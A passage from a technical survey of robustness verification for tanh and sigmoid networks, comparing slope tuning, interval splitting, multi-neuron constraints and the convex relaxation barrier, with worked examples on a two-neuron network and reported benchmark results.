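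Zhang and colleagues also traced the intervals layer by layer in two networks, one on which VeriNet did better and one on which DeepCert did. In both, the more successful tool had mostly narrower intervals in the later layers. They therefore designed NeWise so that its lines never widen a neuron's output range.

NeWise did better than all three competitors on the 11 convolutional networks. It beat the next best tool by between 0.6 and 6 per cent on ten of them, and by 35 per cent on the deepest, which had eight layers. On the nine fully connected networks, however, its average radius was 5 to 12 per cent smaller than those of VeriNet and DeepCert. The paper suggests that convolutional networks may be closer to monotone because they reuse the same weights across a layer, but it does not test this explanation.

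### Tuning the slopes by gradient steps

If no rule suits every network, a verifier can start from a rule and then adjust the lines to each network, as α-CROWN does. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham, 2024) describes the original form of α-CROWN, for ReLU. The lower line for a neuron whose interval contains zero is αy, and any α between 0 and 1 is valid. α-CROWN takes gradient steps on α to raise the bound, and moves any value that leaves this range back to the nearest limit.

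For tanh, the limits are those of the useful slopes on each neuron's interval. A typical search goes through these steps:

1. Compute the interval of each neuron and the range of useful slopes on it.
2. Choose starting slopes by a fixed rule, such as least area.
3. Calculate the intercepts, run back-substitution and find the minimum of the bound over the ball.
4. Calculate how this minimum changes with each slope.
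5. Move all slopes a small step in the direction that raises it, keep them in their ranges, and return to step 3.

The derivative in step 4 has a simple geometric meaning for a network with one hidden layer. Suppose a neuron's upper line touches the curve at t, and the neuron receives y* at the input where the bound is lowest. Turning the line slightly pivots it around the touching point, so increasing the slope by δ changes the line's height at y* by (y* − t)δ. A line that touches to the left of y* should therefore become flatter, which moves its touching point right towards y*.

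In the two-neuron network at ε = 1.238, CROWN's upper line for tanh(x) touches the curve at x = 0.546, and the bound is lowest at x = 1.238. Reducing the line's slope by 0.1 lowers the line there by 0.062, which raises the bound by 0.125 because the weight is −2. Reducing the slope further keeps raising the bound's minimum until the two slopes are equal. After that, the minimum moves to the other end of the ball, and flattening the line more lowers it.

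The method recalculates the intercept for each slope to keep the line valid, so every step of the search is sound. A bad gradient step may lower the bound but can't produce a false certificate. The verifier can therefore stop after any step and keep the best bound so far. It can also stop as soon as the bound becomes positive, since that is enough for a proof even if better lines exist.

### A closed form for the sigmoid function

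For the sigmoid function, Chevalier and colleagues express the intercept directly in terms of the slope. The curve has slope α at z and −z, where

z = arcosh(1/(2α) − 1),

and arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. The upper tangent has the intercept σ(z) − αz and the lower tangent has σ(−z) + αz. Through tanh(y) = 2σ(2y) − 1, these formulas are equivalent to the ones for tanh with artanh. Because they are differentiable, their method, α-sig, can calculate the gradient through them and search over the slopes alone. It also recalculates at every step whether a neuron needs its upper or its lower line.

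The formula is valid only for slopes within the useful range, and it does not apply when the chord is the only useful upper line. The paper prints the test for that case as

u − σ′(u)(u − l) ≤ l.

This can never hold for l < u, because the slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4. The test should compare heights on the curve:

σ(u) − σ′(u)(u − l) ≤ σ(l).

It then checks whether the tangent at the right end passes on or below the left endpoint. Using this test as printed could make a verifier unsound. On [−8, 1], it would allow the tangent at 1 as an upper line, but that tangent has a height of −1.04 at the left end, where the sigmoid is slightly above zero. The corresponding test for lower lines has the same error.

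Chevalier and colleagues compared α-sig with α-CROWN on random, untrained sigmoid networks with four hidden layers of 5 to 1,000 neurons each. Both methods took 300 gradient steps. When all networks had the same weight distribution, α-sig's bounds were better on every network with at least 50 neurons per layer, but by no more than 1.3 per cent. On smaller networks, they ranged from 33 per cent worse to 28 per cent better.

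In a second test, on networks with progressively smaller weights, α-sig did up to 32 per cent worse than α-CROWN on the small networks. α-sig used interval bounds to find the pre-activation intervals, which made them wider than the ones α-CROWN calculated, and its good slopes did not make up for the difference.

The difference in speed was larger. On average, α-sig took 0.10 seconds for the smallest networks and 10 seconds for the largest, while α-CROWN took 37 and 83 seconds. Part of this advantage probably comes from α-sig skipping the work on the intervals. The tests included no tanh networks and no trained ones.

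### Tuning two numbers instead of thousands of slopes

König, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, tune the lines without gradients. To find a touching point for each neuron, they start at the same value s and multiply it by the same factor ψ until the line is valid. The number of multiplications depends on the interval, so different neurons can still have different touching points. SMAC, a general-purpose configuration program, searches for the pair (s, ψ) that gives the highest bound on the margin. It makes 150 attempts for each image, using a statistical model of the earlier results to choose the next pair.

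They compared this with CROWN's binary search on the first 100 test images. For the sigmoid networks the baseline also used α-CROWN's slope optimisation, but the software did not offer it for tanh at the time. On a convolutional tanh network trained on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| ε | Average bound, CROWN | Average bound, tuned | Certified, CROWN | Certified, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0313 | −65.8 | −55.6 | 0 | 0 |
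| 0.0157 | −44.5 | −33.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0078 | −10.8 | −9.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.0039 | −2.30 | −2.26 | 15 | 16 |

The bounds improved at every radius, but only one more image had its bound rise above zero. Over all 16 combinations of network and radius in the study, tuning added eight certificates. The average bound can improve a great deal because of gains on images that remain far from a proof. The paper's percentages also need careful reading, because they are calculated by dividing the improvement by the new bound. An improvement from −15.6 to −5.5 on a sigmoid network therefore counts as 184 per cent, although it removes 65 per cent of the original deficit.

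The sigmoid example requires different lines for two neurons with the same interval, but this search can't provide them because all neurons share the same two numbers. König and colleagues suggest finer control as a next step.

### SLiR on a tanh network

SLiR, a method Kern and colleagues published in June 2026, gives each neuron its own slopes and works for activation functions in general. It first uses gradient descent to find lines that enclose a small area, then tunes their slopes to improve the final bound.

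Searching over the slopes directly made the optimisation unstable. In one test, the objective jumped to much worse values after the first step. SLiR therefore writes each slope as

α = α_min + (α_max − α_min)·σ(θ),

where α_min and α_max are the limits of the useful range and σ is the sigmoid function. The search changes θ, which can take any value, and the slope always stays between the limits. As the intervals may become narrower during the search, SLiR recalculates the limits at every step.

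Tests with other activation functions suggest that both measures help. For MNIST networks with the LogLog function, 1 − exp(−eʸ), SLiR certified 32 images, compared with 24 when it searched over the slopes directly and 25 when it allowed every slope that the curve has on the interval. For tanh on [−1, 1], allowing all of the curve's slopes would raise the upper limit on the slope from 0.816 to 1, but would add only lines that are looser than a useful line throughout the interior.

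Kern and colleagues tested tanh on an MNIST network with six layers of 500 neurons, using ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) and 100 images. They recorded results for the starting lines and again after 20 optimisation steps. One version of SLiR calculates the intercepts exactly from the points where the curve and the line have the same slope, and the other replaces the curve with an envelope of short line segments.

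| Method | Certified at the start | Total time | Certified after optimisation | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 10 | 18.5 s | 20 | 3,579 s |
| SLiR, line segments | 16 | 541 s | 21 | 11,364 s |
| SLiR, exact | 16 | 201 s | 21 | 4,953 s |

Optimisation doubled the number of images that α-CROWN certified but took nearly 200 times as long. SLiR's better starting lines let it certify six more images than α-CROWN before optimisation, but only one more after both methods had tuned their slopes. With 100 images, that difference is too small to rank them. On a sigmoid network of the same size, α-CROWN and the exact version of SLiR both certified 33 images after optimisation.

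For tanh there is no reason to use the version with line segments, since it certified the same number of images and took more than twice as long. The exact version took 38 per cent longer than α-CROWN after optimisation. If time is short, its starting lines are a reasonable compromise, since they certified 16 images in 201 seconds, compared with 20 in about an hour for α-CROWN.

### Tuning has more to gain on wide intervals

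How much a different slope can help depends on the interval. On a symmetric interval [−r, r], the steepest useful upper line is CROWN's. At the right end, this line is above the curve by the gap between CROWN's upper and lower lines, while the flattest useful upper line touches the curve. If the bound is lowest where the neuron's input is r, changing the slope can therefore remove an error equal to that gap.

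| r | Flattest useful slope | Steepest useful slope | Removable error at the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.940 | 0.985 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.816 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.582 | 0.398 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.353 | 0.825 |

On the narrowest interval, the useful lines are almost identical, so tuning can improve very little. In this table, the range of slopes is widest near r = 2 and then shrinks, but the error that tuning can remove keeps growing because even a small change in slope has a large effect at the end of a long interval.

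The measurements partly agree with this. On the convolutional tanh network of König and colleagues, tuning removed 2 per cent of the average deficit at ε = 0.0039, 24 per cent at 0.0157 and 16 per cent at 0.0313. On their convolutional sigmoid networks, the gain disappeared at the smallest radius. But on their fully connected sigmoid network, tuning improved the bounds by a similar proportion at all four radii, and all three additional certificates came at the smallest radius.

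Kern and colleagues found that, over six activation functions other than tanh, optimisation raised SLiR's total from 333 to 360 certificates on MNIST, but only from 103 to 108 on CIFAR-10. They suggest that optimisation may have helped more on MNIST because the pre-activation intervals, and therefore the ranges of useful slopes, were wider. They did not measure the widths, and the two benchmarks also used different networks and radii (8/255 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10).

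## Splitting intervals and bounding several neurons together

The two-neuron network's true radius is unlimited, but with two lines per neuron a verifier can certify a radius of at most 1.636, which the tuned lines reach. To certify a larger radius, the verifier can split an interval into pieces and prove the property on each piece with new lines. It can also bound several neurons with one joint constraint.

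### What one cut buys

When an interval lies on one side of zero, the gap grows with the square of the interval's width, so halving the interval leaves about a quarter of the gap on each half. On [0, 2], the average gap between the least-area lines is 0.280. Splitting at 1 reduces this to 0.081 on [0, 1] and 0.042 on [1, 2], where the curve bends less.

Splitting the interval at zero helps less than this, because two sloped lines already fit tanh unusually well around its inflection point, and the split loses that advantage. On a narrow interval [−r, r] the gap is about r³/6, and on each half the average gap is still about r³/8.

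| Half-width r | Gap on [−r, r] | Average gap on each half | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.0019 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.081 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.398 | 0.280 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.825 | 0.464 | 44% |

On narrow intervals, the best place to cut is away from zero. In the cubic approximation, the best cut is at about 0.63r and removes 32 per cent of the total area, compared with 25 per cent for a cut at zero. On [−1, 1], the lines enclose an area of 0.219 before any cut, 0.163 after a cut at zero and 0.151 after a cut at 0.6. On the wider intervals [−2, 2] and [−4, 4], zero is the best place to cut.

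Splitting a ReLU's input interval at zero makes the linear relaxation exact on each piece, but tanh is curved on every piece, so splitting only reduces the gap. For an interval on one side of zero, reducing the gap a hundredfold takes about ten pieces.

Splitting several neurons also multiplies the cases a verifier must prove. Cutting the intervals of k neurons once each gives up to 2ᵏ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and more than a million for twenty. Splitting is therefore practical only if the verifier can skip most of them.

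### Cutting the input or cutting a neuron

A verifier can also split the input box. Each piece is again a box, so the usual method still applies, and every interval in the network can only get narrower. This works well for networks with a few inputs but not for images. If the 784 weights of the first-layer neuron all have the same size, halving the range of one pixel narrows the neuron's interval by one part in 1,568. To halve the interval, the verifier would have to halve the range of every pixel, which produces 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) boxes.

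Cutting the neuron's own interval [l, u] at a point p halves it with only two cases, y ≤ p and y ≥ p. But the inputs that satisfy y ≥ p no longer form a box, so the simple formula for the minimum of a linear function doesn't apply directly. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN handle this with a Lagrange multiplier, a number μ ≥ 0 that they tune along with the slopes. On the piece where y ≥ p, the product μ(y − p) is never negative, so

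margin(x) ≥ bound(x) − μ(y − p).

After back-substitution, the right-hand side is again linear in the input, and the verifier minimises it over the whole ball. Every μ ≥ 0 gives a sound bound. A well-chosen μ penalises inputs outside the piece so that the minimum no longer falls there.

### Which cut helps the two-neuron network

The margin is 1.05 + tanh(2x) − 2·tanh(x). At ε = 1.636, the best pair of lines gives a lower bound of zero for every x in the ball. At x = 1.013, the true margin is 0.482. The upper line touches tanh(x) there, so the entire gap between the bound and the true margin comes from the lower line for tanh(2x).

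Cutting the interval of tanh(x) therefore gains nothing. The line for tanh(x) is already exact at x = 1.013, and no valid lower line for tanh(2x) on the uncut interval is higher at that point. The weighted gaps of CROWN's lines, 0.70 for tanh(2x) and 0.58 for tanh(x), don't indicate this.

Cutting the interval of tanh(2x) at zero raises the certified radius from 1.636 to 1.93. On the positive half, the lower line for tanh(2x) becomes the chord through the origin, which has zero intercept. If the upper line for tanh(x) has the same slope in x and intercept β, the bound becomes 1.05 − 2β instead of 1.05 − 3β. This reaches zero at β = 0.525. The tangent with that intercept touches tanh(x) at x = 1.296, and the chord has the matching slope when ε = 1.93. On the negative half, the bound is still well above zero at this ε, so the positive half determines the certified radius.

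Because the network has a single input, cutting x at zero cuts both neurons at once, and it also certifies a radius of 1.93. Moving the cut to x = 0.5 raises the radius to 3.39. The cut at zero leaves less area between the lines for both neurons at these radii, so choosing a cut by area can give a smaller certified radius, as can choosing a line by area.

Two cuts, at x = 0 and x = 0.92, certify every radius:

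- For x between −ε and 0, horizontal lines give tanh(2x) ≥ −tanh(2ε) and tanh(x) ≤ 0, so the margin is above 0.05.
- For x between 0 and 0.92, tuned sloped lines give a margin of at least 0.54.
- For x between 0.92 and ε, horizontal lines give tanh(2x) ≥ tanh(1.84) = 0.9508 and tanh(x) < 1, so the margin is above 0.0007.

The proof on the last piece works only if the cut lies above 0.916, where tanh(2x) reaches 0.95. A cut at 1 would leave a larger margin, above 0.014. No single cut is enough to certify every radius, because once ε is large enough, the proof fails on the right-hand piece if the cut is below 0.916 and on the left-hand piece if it is above.

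### How GenBaB chooses its cuts

A network with hundreds of neurons offers too many possible cuts to try them all. GenBaB, the splitting method that Shi and colleagues built into α,β-CROWN, handles tanh and other curved functions. It first attempts an ordinary proof with linear bounds, and starts cutting only if that fails. It then keeps a pool of unproven cases, each with its own list of pre-activation intervals, and repeats these steps:

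1. Take a case from the pool.
2. Choose a neuron and a point at which to cut its interval.
3. Compute a lower bound on the margin for each of the two new cases.
4. Discard a new case if its bound is positive, and put it back in the pool otherwise.

The proof is complete when the pool is empty. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown". Discarding a case early saves work because the method never has to cut it further. GenBaB processes many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

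GenBaB chooses the neuron by estimating how each possible cut would change the final bound. A cut changes only that neuron's lines, so GenBaB can reuse most of the earlier calculation. For each half, it replaces the neuron's lines with new ones, which gives a linear bound on the margin in terms of the neuron's pre-activation. It then substitutes a linear bound on the pre-activation in terms of the input, which it stored during the first attempt, and minimises the result over the ball. The full calculation would instead continue layer by layer to the input. Shi and colleagues call this heuristic Bound Propagation with Shortcuts (BBPS). An older heuristic for ReLU networks stops one layer before the neuron and drops the remaining linear terms, so it ignores how the neuron's value depends on the input.

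GenBaB chooses the cutting point from a lookup table that it prepares once for each network. For every interval with endpoints between −5 and 5, in steps of 0.01, it tries different cuts and stores the one that leaves the smallest total area between the bounding lines on the two pieces. During verification it looks up the nearest stored interval, and cuts in the middle if it finds no valid entry. The table takes 55 seconds to prepare for a tanh network.

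Neither choice affects soundness. A poor cut wastes time, but the two pieces still cover the whole interval.

### Results on tanh networks

Shi and colleagues tested four tanh networks on the first 100 MNIST test images. "6×100" means six layers with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and ConvSmall is a small convolutional network. The last column gives the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample, which is the most any sound verifier could certify.

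| Network | ε | CROWN | Optimised slopes | With splitting | Limit set by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×100 | 0.006 | 18 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| 6×200 | 0.002 | 24 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| 9×100 | 0.006 | 44 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| ConvSmall | 0.005 | 55 | 69 | 75 | 98 |

Most of the improvement comes from tuning the slopes, which adds 14 to 48 images, while splitting adds zero to six. Between 19 and 37 images per network still have neither a proof nor a counterexample.

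VeriNet, which also uses splitting on tanh networks, certified 31, 30 and 16 images on the three fully connected networks. These are fewer than α,β-CROWN certified without splitting, so the tightness of the bound on each piece matters at least as much as the ability to split.

Splitting helped more on CIFAR-10 networks that Shi and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, with ε = 1/255 (about 0.004) in both training and testing. They removed the images that CROWN alone could certify and those for which an attack succeeded, then kept up to 100 of the rest. With a limit of 300 seconds per image, splitting raised the number certified from 25 to 49 on a 4×100 tanh network and from 6 to 10 on a 6×100 one. Because of this filtering, the counts are not certification rates for ordinary images.

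Most of this gain comes from the choice of neuron. On the 4×100 tanh network, splitting with the older heuristic and cuts in the middle certified 34 images. Choosing neurons with BBPS raised this to 48, and adding the table of cutting points raised it to 49. On the 6×100 network, the counts were 8, 10 and 10. The table helped more on networks with GeLU, another curved activation. On the 4×100 GeLU network, it raised the count from 74 to 82. For tanh, cutting in the middle seems good enough, at least on these networks.

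An appendix gives results for larger perturbations, again with 4×100 tanh networks on CIFAR-10:

| ε | Optimised slopes | With splitting | Added by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 25 | 49 | 24 |
| 2/255 | 15 | 26 | 11 |
| 8/255 | 11 | 19 | 8 |

Splitting increases the count by more than 70 per cent at every radius, but the number of added images falls from 24 to 8. This fall would be expected if wider intervals require more cuts, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ε. The appendix doesn't state whether the three rows use the same network and images. If the filter was applied separately at each radius, it removed a different set of easy images each time.

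### Why splitting stalls when the starting bound is loose

On the tanh 6×100 network for MNIST, splitting certified no additional images. Shi and colleagues explain that the bounds on the unproven images were typically too loose before the first split, possibly because the network had not been trained for robustness.

A simple model shows how quickly the number of cases grows when the initial bound is loose. Suppose the bound starts at −D and each successive cut raises it by the same amount g. Every case then needs about D/g cuts before its bound becomes positive, and because each cut doubles the number of cases, the proof needs about 2^(D/g) of them. With g = 0.05, a deficit D of 0.5 requires about 1,000 cases and a deficit of 1 requires about a million. Real gains vary from cut to cut, but doubling the deficit still far more than doubles the number of cases.

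The deficit grows quickly with the perturbation. On the convolutional tanh network that König and colleagues tested, raising ε eightfold made CROWN's average deficit almost 30 times as large. Splitting is most likely to help at radii just above the largest one that the verifier can certify without it. Well above that radius, splitting needs far more than 300 seconds.

To save time, GenBaB updates only the interval of the neuron it cuts, which also limits how much each cut can tighten the bound. The final bound accounts for the side of the cut through the multiplier, but neurons in later layers keep the lines drawn for their original, wider intervals. If most of the slack is in those layers, cutting an early neuron removes little of it. Recomputing all intervals would give tighter lines but take much more computation for each case.

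### The limit on bounding each neuron separately

Instead of splitting intervals, a verifier could use more than two lines per neuron. The tightest convex enclosure of one neuron is the convex hull of its curve over the interval. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* studies the bound obtained by using the full hull for every neuron. No method that encloses each neuron in its own convex region can give a tighter bound on the same intervals, a limit the paper calls a barrier.

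The paper also proves that the same limit applies to a seemingly different approach, which keeps the exact activation functions but lets the values in one layer differ from those computed from the previous layer. It penalizes these mismatches and chooses the penalty coefficients that give the best lower bound. For tanh, as for ReLU and sigmoid, this bound exactly equals the one from the convex hulls.

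With one hidden layer, tuned lines already reach the barrier. The hull bound is a convex function of the input, so replacing each hull with a suitable line that touches it at the bound's lowest point leaves the minimum unchanged. The barrier for the two-neuron network is therefore 1.636, and more lines would not tighten the bound.

The paper reports experiments that measured how much the barrier limits certification in practice. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the hull bound for ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The certified radii were only slightly larger than those from a linear method that needs much less computation. The smallest perturbations that attacks found were consistently 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radii. An attack may miss the nearest counterexample, so the gap between the certified and true radii may be smaller than this.

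These numbers do not apply directly to tanh. Linear bounds are much tighter for tanh than for ReLU on narrow intervals around zero, but they are exact for ReLU on intervals that stay on one side of zero. The loss from the barrier may therefore be larger or smaller for a tanh network than for a ReLU network. The theorem covers tanh, but the experiments do not measure how large the loss is for tanh.

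Splitting overcomes the barrier because the pieces together no longer form a convex region. The paper's framework also excludes some methods that bound several neurons jointly, methods based on limits to how fast the output can change, and methods that give only a high-probability guarantee.

### Constraints on several neurons

Separate bounds treat the outputs of two neurons as if each could take any value in its own enclosure, even when both depend on the same input. In the two-neuron network, the relaxation allows tanh(2x) to be low and tanh(x) to be high at the same x. One joint constraint rules out the harmful combinations:

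tanh(2x) − 2·tanh(x) ≥ −1 for every x.

This follows from the identity used earlier for the margin. The constraint is linear in the two outputs, and adding 1.05 to both sides shows that the margin is at least 0.05 at any radius, without splitting any interval. Finding this constraint amounts to solving the whole problem here, because the network has only two hidden neurons. In a larger network, a constraint on a small group of neurons is one step in the proof, and computing it can take much less work than analysing the entire network.

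PRIMA, which Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, designed for general activation functions, computes such constraints for overlapping groups of typically three to five neurons. For each group it takes these steps:

1. It bounds the possible combinations of pre-activations with constraints on their sums and differences. A group of k neurons has 3ᵏ − 1 of these, which is 26 for three neurons and 242 for five.
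2. It splits the resulting region into parts on which it has tight linear bounds for each activation.
3. It applies those bounds on each part.
4. It computes a convex region, in terms of both inputs and outputs, that contains all the parts.

PRIMA then passes the constraints from all groups to a linear-programming solver. The splitting in step 2 happens within each group, so it does not multiply the number of cases for the whole network. But a layer of 100 neurons has 161,700 groups of three, so PRIMA can use only some of them. It also approximates the convex region, because computing the region exactly takes exponential time in the worst case.

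Müller and colleagues report that PRIMA verified up to 34 per cent more images than earlier methods on tanh networks. This appears to mean percentage points, because on the 9×100 MNIST network above, PRIMA certified 52 of 100 images and DeepPoly, which bounds neurons separately, certified 18. PRIMA also certified more images than DeepPoly on 6×100 (61 against 38), 6×200 (68 against 39) and ConvSmall (30 against 16).

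α,β-CROWN with optimised slopes certified more images than PRIMA on all four networks without any joint constraints or splitting. The difference is 4 to 6 images on the fully connected networks and 39 on ConvSmall. So although joint constraints can pass the barrier in theory, in these tests better use of the ordinary two lines was worth more. The two tools also differ in how they choose lines and compute intervals, so the comparison doesn't show what joint constraints would add to tuned slopes.

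More recently, Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, select only two or three neurons from one layer, using a heuristic adapted from BBPS. They reason that a neuron worth splitting is also one whose separate bounds are too loose. Their method considers sums and differences of the neurons' errors relative to their lines, which gives 4 combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. It tightens the limit on each combination by splitting the selected neurons, bounding every case and keeping the weakest bound.

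Adding this step to the start of Marabou, a complete verifier that otherwise uses DeepPoly's bounds, raised the number of robustness queries it solved from 202 to 301 out of 344. A version that generated joint constraints for nearly all neurons solved only 94, because most queries reached the time limit of almost four hours. The networks included sigmoid and several piecewise-linear activations but not tanh. On the only network with sigmoid, which also contained leaky ReLU, Marabou solved 27 of 36 queries with the selective step and 18 without it.

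### Quadratic bounds

A verifier can also use curved bounds instead of adding constraints. The CROWN paper by Zhang and colleagues describes an extension in which each bound may include a term ηy². For a network with one hidden layer, substituting these bounds leaves a quadratic function of the input to minimise over the ball. In general this function is not convex, and minimising it can be hard. Zhang and colleagues make it convex by using lower bounds that curve upwards for neurons with positive weights and straight upper bounds for neurons with negative weights. Gradient steps then usually find the minimum within a few iterations.

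With this restriction, the method can't pass the barrier. A lower bound that opens upwards can't rise above the lower edge of the convex hull, so with one hidden layer it can't give tighter bounds than tuned straight lines, though it can give tighter bounds than lines chosen by a fixed rule. Passing the barrier would require curves that bend the other way, such as a lower bound that follows tanh where it is concave, but these make the minimisation hard again. The substitution is also harder to continue in deeper networks, because a quadratic function of one layer's outputs is no longer quadratic once those outputs are replaced by their own quadratic bounds. Zhang and colleagues tested the quadratic version only on small ReLU networks.

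### Refinement around a false counterexample

When a proof fails, the relaxation gives an input and neuron values for which the margin is not positive. If the real network would not produce those values from that input, the counterexample is spurious and shows where the enclosure is too loose.

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use this information to decide what to refine. They aim to certify classifiers against changes such as fog or brightness, using a second network to generate the altered images. Such generators often end in sigmoid or tanh. The method attempts a proof and, if it fails, checks whether the values in the counterexample match the actual activation functions. If they match, the counterexample is real and the search ends. Otherwise, the method tightens the enclosure around the point where they differ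 and tries again.

According to Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, two line segments always suffice to exclude a spurious counterexample. For tanh, if the counterexample gives a neuron too high an output at the pre-activation y*, a horizontal segment to the left of the true point (y*, tanh y*) and a segment of slope 1 to its right bound the function from above, because tanh is increasing and never steeper than 1. The bound is exact at y*, so it excludes the counterexample. However, the two segments form a corner that points downwards, so the region below them is not convex and the solver has to treat the two sides as separate cases.

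Some refinements need no extra cases. At ε = 2, CROWN's bound on the two-neuron network is −0.675, at x = 2. The relaxation assigns tanh(2) the value 1.362 there, but the true value is 0.964. Adding a horizontal upper line at 0.964 removes this counterexample and keeps the region convex. The minimum rises to −0.36 and moves to x = 1.31. The true margin there is 0.31, so this counterexample is also spurious and the loop continues.

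The advantage over a fixed set of cuts is that the method refines only neurons involved in an actual failure. It can still need many rounds, because excluding one point may move the minimum only a short distance.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on sigmoid networks, so their experiments do not show how well it works for tanh. Their count of 96 certified images out of 100 on a sigmoid 9×100 network is also doubtful, because Shi and colleagues found counterexamples for eight of the 100. If both counts refer to the same network, images and radius, at least four of the certificates are false. On the other three sigmoid networks in that comparison, the refinement method certified 65, 75 and 63 images, and GenBaB certified 71, 83 and 92.

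## Finding out whether the network or the relaxation limits the radius

A certified radius can be small because a small perturbation changes the network's answer or because the relaxation's lines lie too far from the tanh curve. Telling which also requires an upper limit on the true radius, which an attack (a search for an input that changes the answer) can provide.

### Start with an attack

A common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the ball, computes the gradient of the margin and moves each coordinate a small step in the direction that lowers the margin. It then moves any coordinate that has left the ball back to the edge and repeats. If the margin reaches zero or less, the current point is a counterexample, and the true radius can't exceed that point's distance from x₀. Bisecting the line between that point and x₀ can find a closer counterexample.

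The true radius lies between the certified radius and the distance to the nearest known counterexample. If the certified radius is 0.010 and the nearest known counterexample is 0.012 away, a perfect verifier could increase the certified radius by at most 20 per cent, so the network is limiting the radius. If the nearest known counterexample is instead 0.13 away, the relaxation may be loose, the attack may be weak, or both may be true.

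In the CROWN paper, Zhang and colleagues give both limits for ReLU networks. The values below are average ℓ∞ radii over 100 images, each tested against one randomly chosen rival class:

| ReLU network | Certified radius | Nearest counterexample found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2×1024 | 0.0335 | 0.129 | 3.9 |
| MNIST, 4×1024 | 0.0100 | 0.130 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, 5×2048 | 0.0021 | 0.024 | 11 |
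| CIFAR-10, 7×1024 | 0.0017 | 0.022 | 13 |

On MNIST, the certified radius of the four-layer network is 70 per cent smaller than that of the two-layer one, but the distance to the nearest counterexample found by attacks is almost the same. CLEVER, which estimates the true radius statistically without guaranteeing it, rises slightly from 0.071 to 0.079. The relaxation is therefore the more likely cause of the smaller certified radius, although the attacks may have missed closer counterexamples in the deeper network. The paper gives no attack results for its tanh networks, so the gap between the certified radius and the nearest counterexample is unknown for them.

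Attacks on tanh networks need care because the gradient almost vanishes in the tails. At a pre-activation of 3 the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so a path through two such neurons multiplies the gradient by 0.0001. An attack that uses only the sign of each gradient entry can still work when the entries are small, but not once the computed slope rounds to zero, because the gradient then gives no direction. Running the attack from several random starts helps, but a failed attack is still weak evidence about the true radius of a heavily saturated network.

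### Follow the slack through the layers

If the undecided zone is wide, the next step is to find where the relaxation introduces slack by recording the width of every neuron's interval and the average gap between its bounding lines at several radii, each about twice the one before. Several radii are necessary because a neuron in the flat tail of tanh may have almost no gap until its interval reaches the bend.

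A neuron's proven interval can be wide because the relaxation is loose or because the neuron's value really varies that much. To tell which, one can run many inputs from the ball through the network, including those found by attacks, and record the smallest and largest value each neuron reaches. The neuron's true range contains these values and lies within the proven interval, so the proven interval is at most as many times too wide as the ratio of its width to the recorded width. At the first layer the proven intervals are exact, so any ratio above 1 there comes from incomplete sampling.

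The second-layer neuron from earlier, which receives tanh(2x) − 2·tanh(x) for x in [−ε, ε], shows what such a record looks like. Its input is most extreme at the ends of the ball, so sampling the two ends gives the exact range. The gaps are those of CROWN's lines:

| ε | Larger first-layer gap | Range reached at layer 2 | Range proven at layer 2 | Ratio | Gap at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
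| 0.25 | 0.019 | ±0.028 | ±0.033 | 1.2 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.109 | ±0.163 | ±0.200 | 1.2 | 0.0013 |
| 1 | 0.398 | ±0.559 | ±0.778 | 1.4 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.825 | ±0.929 | ±1.725 | 1.9 | 0.318 |

From ε = 0.5 to ε = 1, the second-layer gap grows 46-fold, while the first-layer gap grows less than fourfold. Most of the second-layer growth comes from the neuron's actual movement. If the gap were computed on the reached ranges instead of the proven ones, it would still grow about 35-fold, from 0.0007 to 0.025. At ε = 2, the slack inherited from the first layer matters more. The gap is 0.318 on the proven interval and would be only 0.092 on the reached one. Better lines in the first layer would therefore help the second layer much more at ε = 2 than at ε = 0.5.

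Running the network on the input where the linear bound is lowest gives the distance between the chosen line and the curve at each neuron. Multiplying this distance by the absolute coefficient from back-substitution gives the amount by which that gap directly loosens the bound. By the loss equation, these products sum over a layer to that layer's direct share of the loss. An early layer with a small share may still cause much of the loss by widening later intervals, so the widths are also worth recording.

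### Change the lines and see whether the bound moves

The next test is to tune the slopes and then split the neurons with the largest shares. It works best at an ε slightly above the certified radius, where a small improvement can complete the proof. If the lower bound on the margin becomes positive, the original relaxation was what prevented the proof at that ε. If the bound rises but stays negative, the original linear bounds were loose, but a counterexample may still exist.

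When tuning or splitting barely improves a bound, it is hard to tell why. Tuning may have reached the barrier for methods that enclose each neuron separately, and splitting may need more time than the verifier has. For example, Shi and colleagues found no counterexample for 29 of the 35 uncertified images on the 6×100 tanh network where splitting did not help. Showing that the network is the limit requires a counterexample just above the certified radius.

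### Why CROWN's radii don't show that tanh relaxes worse

Zhang and colleagues certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0118 for a 3×1024 tanh network on MNIST and 0.0258 for its ReLU counterpart. A certified radius is the true radius multiplied by the fraction of it that the method can certify. The 2.2-fold difference could come from either factor, so we can't conclude from it that tanh is harder to enclose with lines.

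The two networks have different weights. The ReLU network came from earlier work, while for the other activations Zhang and colleagues searched for a learning rate and a weight decay that gave similar accuracy. Weight decay penalises large weights during training, so it affects how wide the pre-activation intervals are. Networks with similar accuracy can still have different weights and different true radii.

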